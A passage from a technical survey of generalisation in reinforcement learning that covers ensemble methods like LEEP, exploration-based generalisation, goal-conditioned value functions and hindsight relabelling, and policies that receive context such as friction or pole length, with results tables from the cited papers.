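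Ghosh and colleagues use small examples to show how much the Bayes-optimal policy can differ from the policies that ordinary training finds. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible MDPs and −200 in the rest, while another always gives 0. Always taking the first action is optimal in 99% of the MDPs, but it loses an average of 1.01 per step, twice as much as choosing between the two at random.

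Another example has two equally likely MDPs and three actions. The first action earns 1 in one MDP and −2 in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third always earns 0. The best policy without memory always takes the third action, which is optimal in neither MDP. A policy with memory can do better in a long episode by trying a risky action once.

Adding randomness to a policy is not a general solution either, because the policy needs to be random only where it is uncertain. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a tree, with the goal at either the far left or the far right, and returns to the top after each failure. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the top and then keeps turning the same way, so it succeeds on half its attempts. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later choice, it succeeds on 19%. If every choice is random, it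 succeeds on about 0.1%.

### LEEP and its results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, approximates the posterior with an ensemble of four policies. It draws four overlapping samples from the training contexts and trains one policy on each, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy. To form the combined policy, it takes the highest probability that any member gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If one member goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. When all the members strongly prefer the same action, the combined policy nearly always takes it.

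Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, which *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. The policy receives only the screen image. It trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels drawn from the full range. They chose four games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, and compared LEEP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, over five runs. LEEP did better on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO on Maze, but by less than LEEP did.

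A wider comparison was much less favourable to LEEP. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on all 16 games, and LEEP had a higher average test score than PPO on only three. The table gives some of the results, along with those of the paper's own method, ExpGen.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
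| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

In Miner, LEEP scored only 1.9 on the training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO. It had failed to learn the game, so its low test score provides little evidence for or against the Bayesian argument.

ExpGen also responds to disagreement between policies, but with purposeful exploration instead of random actions. It trains ten policies to earn reward and a separate policy, with memory, to visit as many different states as possible. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for a few steps, which may bring it to a state where they agree. On Maze, a version that took random actions instead of exploring this way scored 6.2, close to LEEP's 6.6 and well below ExpGen's 8.3. Zisselman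 and colleagues warn that exploring during deployment can be dangerous where one wrong action causes a disaster.

They also found that memory alone does not produce the adaptive behaviour that is optimal under the Bayesian account. In one experiment, they trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. The policy had learned to recognise each training maze from its own movements and then follow a memorised route. In the ordinary, visible Maze game, adding memory to PPO barely changed the test score (5.4 with memory, 5.6 without).

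### Covering more of each training task

Ghosh and colleagues define the training data D as the full dynamics and rewards of the training contexts. A real agent usually learns less than this, because once it has solved a task it mostly repeats the successful route. It can therefore be more uncertain in a new context than their posterior implies, and better exploration during training can reduce that uncertainty.

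Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this on a 5-by-5 grid with the goal in one corner. The agent starts from a neighbouring corner in training and from the corner diagonally opposite the goal in testing. They stored the value of each state and action separately in a table, so what the agent learned about one state could not carry over to similar ones. An agent that explored with occasional random actions and one that favoured less-tried actions both learned the best route from the training corner. Over 100 runs, the agent that explored randomly did poorly and inconsistently from the test corner, while the one that favoured less-tried actions reliably found the best route.

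Jiang and colleagues assume that one policy is optimal in every task, and they use exploration to find it during training. The Bayesian account concerns an agent that has not found such a policy and must act anyway. For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues propose EDE, which explores where an ensemble of value estimates disagrees. On Procgen, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the earlier algorithm it builds on. EDE's exploration bonus excludes uncertainty about which context the agent is in, because visiting a state more often cannot remove it. Including that uncertainty made test results significantly worse.

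Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a test context reachable if the agent could have got into its starting state during training, and unreachable otherwise. The test corner in the grid is reachable because the agent could have walked there, while a new doorway layout in Four Rooms is unreachable because no action can move a doorway. They trained DQN on 40 starting states in Four Rooms and varied how long it kept exploring, from 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. Across 100 runs, longer exploration hardly changed the training return but improved results on both 40 reachable test states and 40 unreachable ones with new doorway layouts.

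A smaller example suggests why exploration also helps in unreachable contexts. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks starts at the end of a different arm and has a different background colour. An agent that trains only on the best routes can choose its action by colour, because the correct direction is always the same for a given colour. It solved all four training tasks but failed on a new colour. When the agent also visits the other arms in every task, colour no longer predicts the correct action, and the agent learns to use position instead.

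The Explore-Go method produces such visits by starting each training episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from this second part. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts. It improved the test results of both DQN and PPO over 20 runs, even though the exploratory steps counted towards the training budget.

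More exploration did not always improve generalisation. A version of DQN that explored throughout training covered more states than Explore-Go but generalised worse, and its value estimates were less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that inaccurate values teach the network new false associations, which cancel some of the benefit of the extra states. They acknowledge that the experiment does not fully separate the effects of coverage and accuracy. Most of their tests also involve reaching a particular state, so there is less evidence for other kinds of task.

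### Copying a policy into an ensemble

Training an ensemble from scratch is expensive. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one policy and then train several new networks to copy it, a process called distillation. They average the outputs of the copies. For tasks that are transformed versions of one another, such as rotations, they prove with high probability that the gap between the optimal return and the ensemble's return on the test tasks is at most

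K·(κ·C₁ + C₂/√N)

where N is the number of copies, and κ measures how far the test transformations can be from the nearest training one. K, C₁ and C₂ depend on the task, the networks and the data. Making more copies shrinks only the second term, so even an infinite ensemble cannot make up for training tasks that are too far apart.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, an original policy that is optimal on the training tasks, and smooth rewards and dynamics. It also restricts the discount factor, much as Chapman and colleagues' theorem for deterministic dynamics does.

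An experiment with ordinary networks agreed with both parts of the bound. A simulated two-dimensional arm had to move its hand to a goal, with its shoulder at different positions on a circle around the goal. The copies trained at two, four or eight evenly spaced positions, and the test used positions anywhere on the circle. The training return was about 1.17 in every case, and the average test returns over 20 runs were:

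| Training positions | Copies | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

One copy trained on eight positions did better than 100 copies trained on four, so here doubling the number of tasks helped more than making the ensemble 100 times larger.

New tasks are not always available, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tested training on more varied data from the same tasks. In a second version, each of four shoulder positions came with its own starting pose for the arm. A single copy trained on the original episodes scored 0.39 on the test. Adding episodes that began in the other tasks' starting poses raised the score to 0.48, and adding random poses raised it to 0.49. The extra data helped without having to match the symmetry the theorem assumes.

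The benefits carried over to Four Rooms, which has no such symmetry. The original policy, trained with PPO and Explore-Go, scored 0.92 on the training contexts and 0.74 on the test contexts. Ten copies trained on its behaviour from varied starting states did significantly better on the test contexts, and collecting the extra data added only about 12% to the steps used in the original training. Averaging the copies may have helped by cancelling their individual errors, as the theorem suggests. But averaging also makes the policy more random where the copies disagree, which LEEP does by design, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

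## Experiments that give the policy its goal

A goal, such as the target position for a box, is usually the easiest part of the context to supply, because the person or program giving the command already knows it and nobody has to measure it. A goal also changes only the reward, so the policy can learn about many goals from one attempt. For example, a push that moves a box 25 centimetres would have moved it just as far if the target had been somewhere else. Most training methods for goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input, use this fact.

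### One value function for every goal

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design that most later work builds on. An ordinary value function V(s) applies to a single goal. A universal value function approximator (UVFA), V(s, g; θ), is one network with parameters θ that estimates value from both the state s and the goal g. Q(s, a, g; θ) estimates the value of taking action a first. The agent takes the action with the highest Q for its current goal, so changing the goal input changes its behaviour without retraining.

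Each goal has its own reward function, R_g(s, a, s′), and its own discount, γ_g(s). When the goal is simply a state to reach, these are:

- R_g = 1 if the next state is g, and 0 otherwise;
- γ_g = 0 at g, and the ordinary discount γ everywhere else.

The zero discount ends the task when the agent reaches the goal, because later rewards don't count towards the return. The same sequence of steps can therefore complete the task for one goal but not for another. If moves always work as intended, a goal n steps away has an optimal value of γⁿ⁻¹.

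Schaul and colleagues tried two kinds of network. The concatenated version joins the state and the goal into one long input. The two-stream version has one network that turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another that turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). A simple function then combines the lists, usually the dot product:

V(s, g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

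When goals are states, the two streams can share their first layers, so what the network learns about a place as a starting point also helps when that place is the goal.

The dot product assumes that a table of values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, has a simple structure. Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter a room only through one door, and γ = 0.9. The optimal values for three goals inside the room are:

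| State | Goal 1 step past the door | Goal 3 steps past | Goal 5 steps past |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Two steps before the door | 0.81 | 0.66 | ? |

Every route from the second state passes through the first and takes two extra steps, so each value in the second row is 0.81 times the one above it. Multiplying one number per state (1 and 0.81) by one per goal (1, 0.81 and 0.66) gives every value in the table, so the table has rank 1. The missing value must be 0.81 × 0.66, or about 0.53, even if the agent has never tried that combination of state and goal. The ratio is no longer constant when some goals are on the near side of the door, so a realistic maze needs more numbers per state and goal. Schaul and colleagues used seven in their main test of unseen goals.

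They also used this structure to speed up training of the two-stream network:

1. Put the known values into a table and factorise it, which means finding a list of numbers for each row and each column whose dot products reproduce the table as closely as possible.
2. Train one network to produce a row's numbers from a description of the state, and the other to produce a column's numbers from a description of the goal.

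On a small two-room grid, training in two stages was about ten times faster than training both streams directly on the values. The first stage can fill a gap in the table, but it can't fill the column for a new goal, which is entirely empty. The goal network from the second stage has to predict that column's numbers from the goal's description, and the prediction is likely to be good only if goals with similar descriptions have similar values.

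The agent can also learn without a table of known values. It takes a recorded step from s to s′, picks any goal g, and applies a version of Q-learning:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a, g) + α·[r_g + γ_g · max Q(s′, a′, g)]

Here r_g is the reward the step would earn under g, the maximum is over next actions a′, and α sets the size of the update. The agent need not have been pursuing g when it took the step. Schaul and colleagues warn that this form of learning tends to be unstable, and they made it steadier by replacing the dot product with γ raised to the distance between φ and ψ, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. On a two-room grid, this version generalised well after training on about a quarter of the state-goal pairs, but it never quite reached optimal behaviour.

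### The first tests on unseen goals

The 2015 experiments are small by current standards, but they show the main contrast between interpolation and extrapolation. Schaul and colleagues measured policy quality on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible.

The interpolation experiment used a 7-by-7 room with deadly lava squares and described each goal as a picture of the desired state. The policy was trained on a random half of the goals and reached a useful quality on the other half. The test was favourable because the training data contained the true values and, with half the goals chosen at random for training, nearly all test goals had a training goal nearby.

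In the extrapolation test, the network was trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth. Policy quality on those goals was only 24%, give or take 8 points. The fourth room was not completely new, because the network had already seen its squares as states and could reuse those features for goals.

Schaul and colleagues also tried the video game Ms. Pac-Man, treating each pellet as a separate goal described by its screen coordinates. They trained 150 separate value functions, one per pellet, and then trained a UVFA on 29 of them. Its predicted value maps for five other pellets resembled the maps the separate functions had learned. The evidence is mostly visual. They describe the resulting policies as decent but give no scores.

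### Learning from failed attempts

A UVFA can learn about any goal from any step, but most steps earn no reward for most goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by acting at random will practically never see a reward other than −1. Better exploration doesn't solve this, because there are too many patterns to visit.

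Hindsight experience replay (HER) stores each episode a second time, as if the agent had been aiming for something that it did in fact achieve. Suppose the arm should push a box to a target 40 centimetres away, but the box stops at 25:

| Push | Box position afterwards | Reward for a 40 cm target | Reward for a 25 cm target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 25 cm | −1 | 0 |

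Moving the target to 25 centimetres turns an episode that failed at the original target into a successful example of a shorter push. The relabelled data are valid because the target influenced which pushes the arm made, but not how the box responded. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use data gathered for another purpose, a rule for computing the reward under any goal, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep the original version of each episode.

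In the bit-flipping problem, DQN solved rows of up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. The main experiments used a simulated Fetch arm and a reward that depended only on whether the arm succeeded. The arm had to push a box to a target on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. For the last task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper.

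HER was crucial to learning these tasks. It worked better with the simple reward than with one that gave partial credit for getting closer. Policies trained in simulation completed the task on a physical arm with no further training. The targets were random positions, with no region set aside for testing, so these results cover new goals within the training range and provide little evidence about goals outside it.

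### Bias when outcomes are random

Relabelling can make an action look reliable when it reaches goals only by chance. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) show this by adding one action to an environment with a finite number of states. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. With 100 states, the action reaches any particular goal 1% of the time. But if HER relabels each such episode with the state where the agent froze, the action appears to have succeeded every time. If half of the replayed episodes keep their original, randomly chosen goals, the apparent success rate is still about 50%. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER overestimates the action's value from every state where the agent isn't frozen, and in their experiment HER learned to always choose the action.

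Blier and Ollivier also prove that HER has no such bias when the state and action fully determine the next state and every target is reachable from every start. Many simulated robot tasks meet the first condition, which helps explain why HER works well on them. For random environments, they propose unbiased algorithms, but these produce noisier updates and learn less efficiently than HER where outcomes are predictable. *USHER* (2022) keeps the relabelling but reweights the relabelled examples, which raised success rates in a range of random environments.

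A predictable environment can look random to a policy that doesn't receive the full context. If friction varies between episodes and the policy doesn't receive it, the same push from the same position will move the box 25 centimetres in some episodes and 40 in others. The proof for predictable environments then no longer applies. Giving the policy the friction value would make the outcome predictable again, so information about the dynamics can also affect how safely a policy learns about goals.

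### Rewards made of known parts

A UVFA handles a new goal by interpolation, which assumes that a small change in the goal causes a small change in value. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, add an assumption about the reward itself. They treat it as a weighted sum of events that the agent can detect:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

The features f record what happened on a step, such as picking up a ball, and the weights w define the task. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted future totals of each feature. The sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight, is the policy's value on any task defined by such weights, including tasks introduced after the policy was trained.

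Suppose one policy has learned to collect televisions and typically picks up six televisions and one ball. Another has learned to collect hats and typically also picks up two televisions and two balls. A new task pays +1 for a television and −1 for a ball. Ignoring discounting, the first policy is worth 5 on this task and the second is worth 0, and the agent can calculate both values without trying either policy on the task. Generalised policy improvement repeats this comparison at every step and takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. If the successor features are accurate, the agent does at least as well as it would with the best old policy.

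Old policies can still be a poor basis for a new task. In an example from Borsa and colleagues, a traveller knows one place with perfect coffee and no food, and another with perfect food and no coffee. Finding a place that serves both requires research, which carries a small penalty, so a traveller who wants only coffee or only food never does it. When both matter equally, the two old policies therefore lead only to the places the traveller already knows, worth about 0.71 each, while a balanced café would be worth 1 minus the penalty.

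Universal successor features combine the two approaches. The network receives the state and a second set of weights, z, and predicts the successor features of the policy that would be best for z. The agent can then evaluate the policies it trained on, the network's approximation of the best policy for the new task, or any others. Adding candidates does not always help. Borsa and colleagues' error bound has one term for the distance between the new task and the nearest candidate, which an extra candidate can reduce, and another for the worst prediction error among the candidates, which it can increase.

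The experiments took place in a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw through a first-person camera. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one type of object. The test tasks used new combinations of weights, some of them negative, although the agent had never experienced a negative reward. Over ten runs, every method generalised fairly well, but those that used the structure of the reward did considerably better than standard UVFAs. Using the four training policies to choose actions in new tasks also worked better than using the network's guess alone. The guess worked almost as well when training covered a wider range of z, but that comparison had only three runs.

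This kind of generalisation depends on a suitable list of events to use as features. Four features are enough to describe any preference among four types of object. But a reward for bringing a box within 7 centimetres of an arbitrary target would need a separate feature for each target, so interpolating over coordinates is the more natural choice for such tasks.

### Updating all goals at once

HER usually adds one or a few goals to each episode. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEO, a method that updates every goal after every step. An ordinary UVFA would have to process each step 512 times to update 512 goals. LEO's network takes only the state as input, not the goal, and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action, so one pass updates them all. To pursue a particular goal, the agent uses that goal's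 values.

The experiment tested LEO on an adapted version of Craftax, a survival game. The game generates a new world for each episode, so a specific target state would be useless as a goal. The 512 goals instead include standing next to a tree, holding exactly five pieces of wood and making a diamond pickaxe. LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, while relabelling each step with every goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

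Over five runs on the full game, LEO had a higher average success rate than three baselines that received the goal as an input: PPO, PQN (the algorithm that LEO builds on) and PQN with HER. On a simpler version with 136 goals, it beat PQN but did worse than PQN with HER. In the full game, it also did worse than the baselines on many of the easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to LEO using the goal only at a late stage. A network that receives the goal at the start can devote all of its computation to that goal, whereas LEO has to compute outputs for all 512.

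Dual LEO trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO. For example, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal on its own. LEO learned to do it early but badly, which still produced some successful attempts, and the ordinary network used those to learn a much better policy. Versions of Dual LEO had the best average results on both sets of goals. The comparison suggests that a goal input helps a policy act well even when the learning algorithm doesn't need it.

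These experiments test familiar goals in new worlds. LEO has outputs for only 512 goals, and it cannot interpolate between them because it treats them as unrelated items. For a simulated ant-like robot in a maze, where any position can be a goal, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and rounded each target to the nearest grid point. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller of two mazes and roughly tied with the best other method in the larger. The researchers note that a grid would not be practical for goals with many dimensions.

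### What a goal description can express

The form of the goal limits what a user can ask for. If the input is a pair of coordinates for the box, the user cannot request a particular orientation. A complete target state specifies too much, because it includes the arm's joint angles as well as the box's position, and the policy may match those angles even when they do not matter to the user. A picture of the finished task has a similar problem, since it shows the arm and the box together without indicating which of them matters.

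Goal descriptions also differ in how much they help with new goals. Nearby coordinates usually mean similar tasks, so a network can interpolate between them, which it can't do with arbitrary goal numbers. A condition such as "holding five pieces of wood" applies in worlds the agent has never seen, but a new condition needs a description that relates it to the old ones. Language can provide such descriptions, which is one reason to train policies that take instructions in language.

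HER already allowed goals that specify only part of the state, and its robot experiments used only the object's position. But the designer had to choose the relevant part before training. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, make this choice an input. The policy receives a reference state g and a query q, which is a list of ones and zeros marking the variables that count. An attempt succeeds when

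(1/k) · Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where k is the number of ones in the query and ε is a tolerance. If the variables are the box's two coordinates and the gripper's height, the query (1, 1, 0) asks for the box's position and accepts any height. Each goal is therefore a set of acceptable states. During training, the method pairs states from recorded episodes with random queries, so one achieved state provides examples of many different goals.

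Vélez García and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks for learning from recorded data without new trials. They combined it with five learning algorithms and compared it with two versions of HER. One version used complete states as goals, and the other used only the variables that the designer had selected in advance for the official test. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the five algorithms except in the ant maze.

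| Tasks | Complete state | Query | Variables selected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating cubes and other objects | 24.5 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Moving a point through a maze | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Ant maze, GCIVL algorithm | 82 | 54 | 91 |
| Ant maze, GCIQL algorithm | 61 | 30 | 65 |
| Ant maze, CRL algorithm | 21 | 28 | 94 |

Queries helped most in manipulation, where complete states include many irrelevant details. They made little difference for the moving point, whose position is already the whole goal. In the ant maze, training on random queries made two of the three algorithms in the table much worse, even though the ant's complete state also contains irrelevant variables and selecting the relevant ones in advance helped all three. Vélez García and colleagues note that mixing many queries can cause interference during training.

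In a task with a single cube, one trained policy could pursue the cube's position, its rotation, a position in the air or a position for the gripper, depending on the query. It still had difficulty when a query specified both the cube's position and its orientation. The method also needs a state made up of separate, meaningful variables, which a camera image does not directly provide.

Even when a goal is precise, reaching it can be defined in different ways. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, compare three common definitions. One rewards every visit to the goal, another rewards being there at an exact time, and the third rewards arriving within a time limit. They prove that these can require different policies in the same environment. In their example, an agent can cross a river by a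 slow bridge or by a jump that rarely succeeds. If the time limit is too short for the bridge, the agent should jump, but with more time it should take the bridge. The coordinates of the far bank are the same in both cases, so a policy that has to handle different deadlines would need the deadline as input too.

### Goals outside the training range

The fourth room in the 2015 maze was difficult because its goals lay outside the region used for training. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations instead of collecting reward. The method, BFP, describes a new situation as a familiar one plus a difference. It retrieves an example from the demonstrations, called the anchor, and subtracts the anchor's observation and goal from the current ones to get the residual.

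In one simulated task, the arm pushes a cube to a target. The training targets' horizontal coordinates are between 0 and 0.3 metres, and the test targets' are between −0.3 and 0. For a target at −0.2, the policy could use an anchor at 0.1 and a residual of −0.3. The training data contain targets at 0.1 and pairs of targets 0.3 metres apart, but they never combine that anchor with that residual.

This makes the new goal a missing entry in a table whose rows are anchors and whose columns are residuals. As in the corridor example, a low-rank structure makes it possible to fill in that entry. BFP computes each part of its output as a dot product between a list of numbers for the residual and a list for the anchor. The output guides flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of actions. The policy can therefore represent several ways of doing a task, whereas one that predicts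 a single action might average them into an action that doesn't work.

Jung and colleagues prove that the error on unseen goals is at most a constant times the training error, provided that the low-rank structure holds, the residuals resemble those in training, and some technical conditions are met. The requirement on residuals limits how far the policy can extrapolate. When the training targets span 0.3 metres, no residual between them is larger than 0.3, so the farthest target that an anchor at 0 can reach is −0.3, which is also where the test range ends. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, BFP converts extrapolation over goals into combinatorial interpolation over anchors and residuals.

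The five simulated tasks were pushing, picking up and stacking cubes, moving a ball with a robotic hand, and rotating a pen. Two of these had an easier and a harder version, which made seven settings. The physical tests used a Kinova arm to place a mug on a plate and to insert a pipette into a test tube. The table gives success rates (%) on unseen goals.

| Method | Simulation, camera input | Simulation, exact state | Real mug | Real pipette |
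|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFP | 79 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| Bilinear transduction | 58 | 86 | 45 | 34 |
| Ordinary flow policy | 30 | 43 | 18 | 18 |

The ordinary flow policy receives the same goal but does not use anchors. Bilinear transduction, the earlier method that BFP extends, uses anchors and residuals, but it matches anchors by time and predicts a single action sequence. Another baseline, with a known geometric symmetry built in, scored 42% in simulation with cameras and 78% with exact states.

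With camera input, the ordinary flow policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials on training goals, compared with 97% for BFP. The flow policy had learned to use its goal input, but only within the training range. Replacing a simple network with a transformer, a more expressive design, lowered the flow policy's success on unseen goals from 30% to 20% but raised BFP's from 59% to 69%.

The physical experiments tested one trained policy per method, with 100 trials on unseen positions of the plate and 110 on unseen positions of the test tube. BFP's advantage over the ordinary policy is large in both tasks. Its six-point advantage over bilinear transduction with the mug is small for that number of trials, but the pipette result is more convincing. The robot estimated the plate's position from a depth camera, so the goal input contained some error, as it would in ordinary use.

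In separate simulated comparisons, image features from a pretrained network gave 76% success on unseen goals, against 45% when the policy learned its own features from the demonstrations. Learning which anchors to retrieve gave 81%, against 66% for random anchors. Jung and colleagues also found that errors tended to be larger when the residual was unlike those in training, so an operator could identify risky goals before running the robot.

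All of this requires a goal made of a few numbers whose differences are meaningful. The difference between two plate positions indicates how the arm's movement should change, but subtracting one photograph or sentence from another gives no such simple instruction. Jung and colleagues leave image and language goals to future work.

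## Simulations that give the policy the true dynamics

Outside a simulator, mass and friction are harder to supply than a goal. Experiments with oracle policies, which receive the true values, measure how much a policy could gain from them and provide a point of comparison for methods that must use estimates.

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a library for experiments of this kind. Researchers had been testing generalisation on their own modifications of standard tasks, which made their results hard to compare. Different papers on cartpole, for example, used different ranges of pole length. CARL sets common ranges and lets the experimenter show each setting to the policy or hide it. Real systems fall between full knowledge of these settings and none. As Benjamins and colleagues point out, a robot may detect that its leg is broken, have only a noisy measurement of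 the floor's friction, and have no way to observe the mass of an external object.

The version that Benjamins and colleagues used for their later experiments has 20 environments. The simplest, a car on a hill, has a state of two numbers, while a simulated humanoid has a state of 299. The environments also include Super Mario levels and an RNA design task.

### Which settings matter

In Pendulum, one of the simplest tasks in CARL, a motor must swing a rod upright and hold it there. Benjamins and colleagues used SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to train a policy on the task's default settings. They then multiplied one setting at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2 and ran the same policy without giving it the new value as input.

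Changing the starting angles or speeds hardly affected the results. But the policy did much worse at some values of gravity, rod length, maximum speed and the simulator's time step. It did poorly when the maximum speed was below about 0.7 times the default, and abruptly better above that. Rod length had a more gradual effect, with poor results for both very short and very long rods.

This experiment shows which settings affect the policy, but not whether giving it their values as input would help, because the policy trained with only one value of each. Some of the altered pendulums are also harder for any policy to control, and extreme settings can make the task impossible.

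Benjamins and colleagues compared one general policy with a set of specialists to tell whether low scores came from a poor policy or a hard task. They drew 64 pole lengths for cartpole, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the default. The general policy trained on all 64 in turn, without receiving the length, and each specialist trained on one. On these lengths, the general policy's typical score was at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and it finished about 40% fewer episodes. The difference was smaller in a similar experiment with rod length in Pendulum.

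The difference is an estimate of the optimality gap, but withholding the pole length from the general policy may not have caused it. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris had noted that the cart should follow a falling pole whatever its length, so one policy might be able to balance the pole in all 64 tasks. In that case, the difference would come from the difficulty of learning 64 tasks with one network. The comparison did not include a general policy that received the length, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

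### Adding the true values to the input

Other CARL experiments did compare policies with and without the true values. Benjamins and colleagues used Walker, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and varied the viscosity of its surroundings between 1 and 2.5 times the default. One policy received no context, another received every adjustable setting, and a third received only the viscosity.

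Both policies with context learned faster and more steadily, and reached a higher final score in training. On 200 test contexts, the policy without context failed much more often, and only the policy that received just the viscosity avoided a large drop in performance. The other settings never changed, so they could not help the policy tell contexts apart and only added inputs that the network had to learn to ignore. This comparison had only five runs. Context helped in most CARL environments, but neither supplying every setting nor supplying only those that changed was consistently better.

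The result was different in Pendulum, where Benjamins and colleagues varied the rod length between 1 and 2.2 times the default and found no meaningful difference in average performance between policies that received the length and policies that did not. The policies that received it did better on some unseen lengths but much worse on one part of the test set. Some of the 20 runs never learned the task, which made the estimates so imprecise that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

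In cartpole, whether context helped depended on which settings varied together. When pole length and the time between actions both varied, the policy with context handled more of the test settings, especially those with long gaps between actions. When pole length and gravity varied, the policy without context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects partly cancel. A longer pole falls more slowly and stronger gravity makes it fall faster, so doubling both leaves the pole's motion much the same. This could explain why the policy didn't need context, but not why context made the results worse. Neither kind of policy reliably handled new combinations of familiar values.

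### Ways to feed the context into a network

All of these policies received the context by concatenation, joined to the state in one long input. If s is the state and c is the context, each unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum

w_s·s + w_c·c + b

and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The context therefore shifts the sum by the same amount in every state. If the context should change how the policy responds to the state, the network has to build that interaction from many such units.

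Suppose a motor's wiring is sometimes reversed. The correct force is c·x, where x is a position error and c is 1 for normal wiring and −1 for reversed wiring. Two ordinary units can compute |x + c| − 1, which equals c·x when x is between −1 and 1. But if x is 3 and the wiring is reversed, this formula gives 1 instead of −3. A network that learned the formula from small errors would push the wrong way when the error is large.

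A hypernetwork avoids this by generating the weights of another network. In the motor example, it could turn c directly into the number that multiplies x, and the rule would then hold for errors of any size. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in the Decision Adapter, which generates the weights of a small module inside the policy from the context. It did better than concatenation on tasks where the policy needed the context. It also kept working when irrelevant context values changed between training and testing, a change that made policies with concatenated context fail. That could matter on real machines, where the measured settings are likely to include some that don't affect the task.

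*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on two groups of simulated tasks. In the overlapping group, one policy can do well in every context without being told the context. These tasks vary continuous settings such as mass and friction, or gravity and motor strength. In the non-overlapping group, any policy without context or memory must do badly in at least one context, usually because some contexts reverse the motors or swap two controls. Each policy trained on 20 contexts. The scores below combine training and test contexts and are scaled so that 1 is each task's upper bound.

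| Tasks | No context | Concatenation | Decision Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Non-overlapping | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In these experiments, policies without the context scored much lower when contexts required conflicting actions, and slightly lower or no lower when they did not. Theorem 1 does not specify the size of this drop. On the non-overlapping tasks, supplying the context by concatenation raised the score by 0.33, and replacing concatenation with the Decision Adapter added another 0.03.

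### A world model that receives the context

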